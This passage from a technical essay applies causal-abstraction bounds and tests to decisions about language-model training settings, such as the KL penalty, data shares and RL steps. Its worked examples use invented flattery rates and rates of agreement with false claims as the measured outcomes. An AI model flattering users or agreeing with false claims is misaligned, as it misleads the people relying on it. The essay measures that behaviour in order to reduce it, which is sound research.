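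Most often, a team wants to choose between settings. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, use a bound that gives the tolerance for this case. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the chosen action. Let $\mu(a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ in the detailed model and $\mu'(\omega(a))$ the expected reward of its counterpart in the coarse one. Then

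$$|\mu(a) - \mu'(\omega(a))| \le s + e.$$

Here $e$ is the abstraction error, the largest distance for any action between the summarised detailed reward and the coarse model's reward, and $s$ is the largest distance between the detailed reward and its summary. For example, if a team records flattery rates to the nearest 2 percentage points, rounding moves each rate by at most 0.01, so $s$ is at most 0.01. Both are Wasserstein distances, which are never smaller than the difference between the two rewards' averages, and we can add them by the triangle inequality.

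With $e = 0.02$, $s+e$ is 0.03. Suppose the coarse model predicts flattery rates of 0.20 and 0.27 for two settings. The first setting's true average is at most 0.23 and the second's is at least 0.24, so the predicted order is correct. With predictions of 0.20 and 0.25, the true averages could be 0.23 and 0.22, which reverses the order. In general, two settings keep their order if their predictions differ by more than $2(s+e)$, or 0.06 here. The tolerance for $s+e$ is therefore half the smallest predicted difference the team wants to act on.

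The guarantee covers averages over seeds, not single runs. If the true averages are 0.23 and 0.24 and runs have a standard deviation of 0.03, two single runs will be in the wrong order about 40% of the time. Seed noise can also inflate $e$, because a coarse model that predicts only one number has a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.03 from such runs, even if the number is exactly their average. A team that cares only about averages can define $s$ and $e$ as differences between averages, and the argument about order still holds.

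Dyer and colleagues use the bound to screen actions. Their algorithm tries every action in the coarse model, discards those that look worse than the best by more than a threshold, and tests the rest in the detailed model. If the threshold is $2(s+e)$ and the coarse averages are accurate, the action that is best in the detailed model is never discarded. For example, a team might predict flattery rates of 0.10, 0.13, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.25 for five training configurations. With $s+e=0.03$, the threshold is 0.06, so the team can drop the last two and test only the first three in full-size runs.

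Dyer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated epidemic, where the task was to choose which of ten communities to lock down. The coarse simulator had four communities and longer time steps. With a small enough threshold, running 20 trials in the coarse simulator and then 100 in the detailed one lost less reward than running a standard algorithm only in the detailed one. Here the best detailed option belonged to the best coarse option, so a small threshold carried little risk. They acknowledge that people may not know $s+e$ in practice, and that estimating it takes many trials because it is a worst case over all actions.

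### Four possible decisions

The invented flattery experiment shows how the decision depends on the tolerance. Four ways of reaching a KL distance of 0.37 gave these average flattery rates. (The labels are also invented.)

| Implementation | Flattery rate |
|---|---|
| Weaker penalty | 0.50 |
| More steps | 0.54 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.61 |
| Different reward function | 0.47 |

With five seeds each, these averages are uncertain by about 0.03 either way.

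**Accept.** A team can accept a variable if one prediction fits every implementation on its list to within the tolerance, after adding an allowance for noise to the error. Suppose the tolerance is 0.12 and the allowance is 0.03. The original forecast of 0.58 misses the lowest rate by 0.11, or 0.14 with the allowance, which is too much. But a forecast of 0.54 misses by at most 0.07, or 0.10 with the allowance, so the problem is in the equation, and the team should refit it and keep the variable.

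**A team can limit acceptance to listed implementations.** With a tolerance of 0.07, no single forecast fits all four implementations. Without the one that raises the learning rate, the rates range from 0.47 to 0.54, and a forecast of 0.505 misses by at most 0.035, or 0.065 with the allowance, which is within the tolerance. A team that never raises the learning rate can accept the KL distance on that condition. It must state the condition precisely enough for a colleague to tell whether a new run qualifies.

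**The team can split the variable or add another.** If it needs the higher learning rate, it can add the learning rate to the coarse model and forecast 0.505 at the usual value and 0.61 at the higher one. Splitting replaces a variable with its components, such as a Python share and a C share instead of a single code share. Either way, the team must be able to determine the new variable's value before it sees the outcome, and the improvement in the forecasts must hold in new runs. The forecast of 0.61 is also based on a single implementation, so the team should test another way of reaching the same distance at the higher learning rate.

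**Reject.** If the tolerance is 0.02, the noise alone exceeds it, so the team first needs more seeds. If the differences persist, the team will need a separate forecast for almost every implementation, and the KL distance may no longer improve the forecasts. The team can check this by removing the distance from the coarse model, and should drop the variable if forecasts for new runs get no worse.

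Narrowing should probably be the default. Four successful implementations are weak evidence that a fifth will succeed, so even a variable that passes every test should be accepted only for implementations like those tested.

By these rules, all three training quantities need conditions:

| Variable and decision | Outcome measured | Allowed implementations | Main source of error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
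| KL penalty coefficient: accept within one program | Average performance or another outcome the team has tested | Same estimator, placement, normalisation, reference rule, reward, base model, data lag and stopping rule | Different penalties that share one coefficient | Add the type of penalty as a variable |
| Share of a data source: accept at a fixed scale | Loss on a given kind of text | Same model size, total tokens, documents, order and training stage, with a stated rule for which sources shrink | Repetition of small sources | Add the number of passes and total tokens; separate pretraining from fine-tuning |
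| Number of RL steps: accept within one recipe | Average performance on problems like those in training | Same starting checkpoint, batch, task mix, reward, loss and penalty, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | Changes in batch size or in the performance ceiling | Count answers when the batch size changes; add whatever moves the ceiling |

None of these decisions extends to comparing specific behaviours, such as flattery, across different pipelines.

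### Giving a failed variable an averaged meaning

A team may want to keep a variable that fails, perhaps because its planning documents only mention a code share. It can then define "raise code by one point" as a specific mixture of ways to do so. Tsao and colleagues give three conditions under which the resulting average effect has its usual meaning in a linear model. The intervention must set the components independently of whatever normally determines them, the components must still add up to the stated total, and one more point must have the same effect at every starting value. The last condition seems unlikely to hold for data shares, because repeating a small source helps less and less. The team would then have to report an average effect for each starting share instead of a single slope.

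An estimate can also reflect a different mixture from the one a team plans to use. Suppose each extra point of Python raises a score by 1 and each extra point of C raises it by 2. Suppose also that a company changed a filter, this happened to add equal amounts of both, and an analyst uses the change to estimate the effect of code. Economists call the filter an instrument, a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the treatment. The estimate is 1.5 per point of code, which is correct for the filter change. A developer then adds two points of Python and removes one point of C. This also raises the code share by one point, but the estimate is wrong here because the score doesn't change ($2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$). (The effects and mixtures come from one of Tsao and colleagues' simulated cases, and the training story is invented.)

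Defining the average may also require new arrows in the coarse model. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of two insurance companies that sell cheap and expensive plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one cheap plan and 10% under the other. The first company sells the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, and the second does the reverse. If we define "give the customer a cheap plan" by each company's usual mixture, claims succeed 74% of the time at the first company and 26% at the second.

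The company affects claims only through the plan, so the detailed model has no direct arrow from company to claim. The coarse model needs one because "cheap" no longer determines which plan a customer has. The same problem could arise with two teams that both report $\beta = 0.5$. In the single-token example of KL penalties, agreement with false claims ended at 88% with $k_1$ in the reward and 81% with $k_3$ in the loss. If one team uses $k_1$ in the reward for 80% of its runs, the other uses it for 20%, and both use $k_3$ in the loss for the rest, their average agreement rates are 86.6% and 82.4%. A coarse model that pools their runs needs an arrow from team to agreement, even if the teams differ in nothing else.

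Xia and Bareinboim also show that if an ambiguous variable affects two outcomes, the coarse model must allow for a hidden common cause of both. For instance, among runs labelled $\beta = 0.5$, flattery and answer length may rise and fall together because both depend on the type of penalty. They prove that, with such additions, a coarse model can be built to match the detailed one on every observational, interventional and counterfactual question, as long as coarse interventions are interpreted as averages in this way.

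Averaging over methods is sound for planning many runs with a stable mixture of methods, but poor for predicting a single run whose method is known, because it discards the most useful information.

### Learning a replacement variable

Instead of averaging over implementations, a team could look for a better grouping of them. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, learn a variable $T$ that summarises detailed variables $X$ and still controls an outcome $Y$. They minimise

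$$I(X;T) - \lambda\, I_c(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(T)),$$

where $I(X;T)$ is the information that $T$ retains about $X$, and $I_c$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from setting $T$. A larger $\lambda$ favours control over compression.

The single-token example shows what such a variable could look like. It had five types of penalty, which ended at three levels of agreement:

| Value of $T$ | Types of penalty | Agreement |
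|---|---|---|
| 1 | $k_1$ in the reward, $k_2$ in the loss | 88% |
| 2 | $k_1$ in the loss, $k_3$ in the reward | 100% |
| 3 | $k_3$ in the loss | 81% |

If all five types are equally common, naming the type takes 2.32 bits on average, while naming the value of $T$ takes 1.52 bits and predicts agreement just as well. But the grouping is valid only for this outcome. In real training, $k_3$ in the reward made runs collapse, while some runs with $k_1$ in the loss behaved as if they had no penalty. A team that also cared about stability would have to separate these two types.

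Simoes and colleagues tested the method on three toy problems, in which the outcome depended on whether a number was odd or even, on the sum of two variables, or on interacting mutations in a mouse gene. When set to maximize control, the method found the right variable in 100%, 98% and 95% of attempts, respectively. A version that used correlations instead of causal effects failed on the two problems with confounding. The advantage of using causal effects matters less to a developer who sets every configuration deliberately.

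The method requires discrete variables and causal effects that researchers know or can compute from their data. Researchers must also choose how many values $T$ may have and how likely each implementation of a value is. Simoes and colleagues treat all detailed interventions as equally likely. If the learned groups are too broad, the result is again an average that depends on the chosen distribution.

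A more ambitious approach learns a coarse model from detailed measurements. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* assumes that the detailed variables influence each other only through a small number of factors. Each factor must have at least one detailed variable that influences no other factor, and at least one that no other factor influences. The paper proves an upper limit on the average abstraction error that is proportional to the learning objective, so a model that fits better has a lower limit on its error.

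The proof assumes that both models share the same context and that the learned equations are Lipschitz, meaning an output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Even if these assumptions are reasonable, the error bound can be too high to be useful. Each link in a causal chain can multiply the squared error by $2L^2\ell^2$, where $L$ and $\ell$ are the fixed multiples for two kinds of equation. If both are 1, the squared error can still double at each link and grow about a millionfold over 20 links. A training run has thousands of updates, so the bound would be of little use for a model that follows every update. It is more promising for a model with a few checkpoints.

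The paper's experiments use synthetic data and small networks. In networks that use 96 hidden neurons to test whether a number is divisible by 6, one of three learned factors had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The researchers had to specify the number of factors in advance. For training runs, nobody could set a learned factor in a configuration file either. It is usually better to try adding a setting with a known meaning first, such as the type of penalty. A learned factor must also pass tests on new runs, because a flexible enough map can fit almost any coarse model.

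### A tolerance chosen to suit the answer

The person who sets the tolerance may want the variable accepted. A team that has already published a chart of flattery against $\beta$ could find an error of 0.08 and only then decide that errors up to 0.10 are acceptable.

It helps to set the tolerance before the runs and to base it on a decision the team will make. If the team uses the chart to choose between settings whose forecasts differ by 0.06, the tolerance should be 0.03, and 0.10 is too large. The team should also publish the error so that readers with stricter needs can decide for themselves. These steps don't prevent a team from choosing implementations it knows are similar, so someone with no stake in the result should nominate at least a few, preferably those on which the coarse model is most likely to fail.

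### An incomplete detailed model

Nobody can list every detail of a training run, so the detailed model may omit how a particular processor behaved, a change in a software library or the contents of a badly labelled data file. One could therefore object that comparing a coarse model with an incomplete detailed one proves little.

Comparing forecasts with real runs limits the damage from omitting a factor, because real runs include the effects of factors the team forgot to list. An omitted factor that varies during the test adds to the measured seed noise or to the differences between implementations, but the test can't detect the effect of one that stays constant. For example, twenty runs on one cluster can't show what would happen on another. The largest forecast error the team observes is therefore evidence of a lower bound on the worst-case error, and acceptance covers only the conditions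 that varied in the test or that will remain the same.

### Changing the penalty and the number of steps together

Two variables that work separately can fail when both change. Take the invented gold reward curve $R(d) = d(1 - 0.5\log d)$ again, where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance. Suppose that under a strong penalty $d$ levels off, going from 2 after 1,000 steps to 2.1 after 4,000. Under a weak penalty, it goes from 2.5 to 6. The gold rewards are then:

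| | 1,000 steps | 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Weak penalty | 1.35 | 0.62 |

A team that starts with the strong penalty and 1,000 steps will find that weakening the penalty adds about 0.05 and training for longer adds about 0.01. Adding both effects to its starting result, the team will expect about 1.37 from making both changes, but the result is actually 0.62. An error measured only on single changes therefore isn't enough to justify a ranking that includes joint changes. The maximum in the definition of $e$ has to cover every combination the team might choose.

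A joint test should train all four combinations with several seeds. The interaction is the effect of extra steps under the weak penalty minus their effect under the strong one, here −0.74. It is zero if the two effects add up. Detecting an interaction takes twice as many seeds per combination as detecting an equally large gap between two settings, because the estimate includes noise from four averages instead of two. The earlier seed formula becomes $n \approx 31.4\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is now the interaction. With a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs and an interaction of 0.05 in the flattery rate, that is 12 seeds per combination, or 48 runs. If the learning rate is constant after warm-up, the team can measure each run at both 1,000 and 4,000 steps and needs only 24 runs. The two measurements then share a seed, so the analysis should use the change within each run.

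An interaction between two variables is no reason to reject either, since the coarse equation can include it. The team also has to check that each combination has a determinate effect, for example by reaching 4,000 steps with fresher or more outdated training answers and by applying the weak penalty with each estimator in use. Another run could start with the strong penalty and switch to the weak one halfway. If the result doesn't fit the coarse model, the model is valid only for constant penalties.

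A team that stops each run at a target KL distance can't set the number of steps independently, so it should test the penalty together with the target distance instead.

### Signs of a wrong acceptance

A team that has accepted a variable should keep comparing its forecasts with new runs. Several patterns suggest that the acceptance was a mistake:

- Forecasts miss by much more for a new implementation than they did for implementations held out of the original test.
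- The misses line up with something the coarse model omits, such as the software version, the base model or the team that ran the training.
- The same change in the variable improves the outcome in one pipeline and worsens it in another.
- The fitted effect moves each time the team adds a batch of runs, by more than seed noise can explain.
- Runs with the same value fall into two clusters. This can be real instability, but it can also mean that two treatments share a label.
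- Two outcomes remain strongly correlated among runs with the same value, as they would if both depended on a hidden difference in implementation.
- People increasingly explain misses by calling the runs "failed" and excluding them.

If one of these patterns appears, the team should go back to using the variable only for the implementations already tested, and run the new implementation with several seeds before changing the equation. Refitting first would spread the error over all the forecasts and make its source harder to find.
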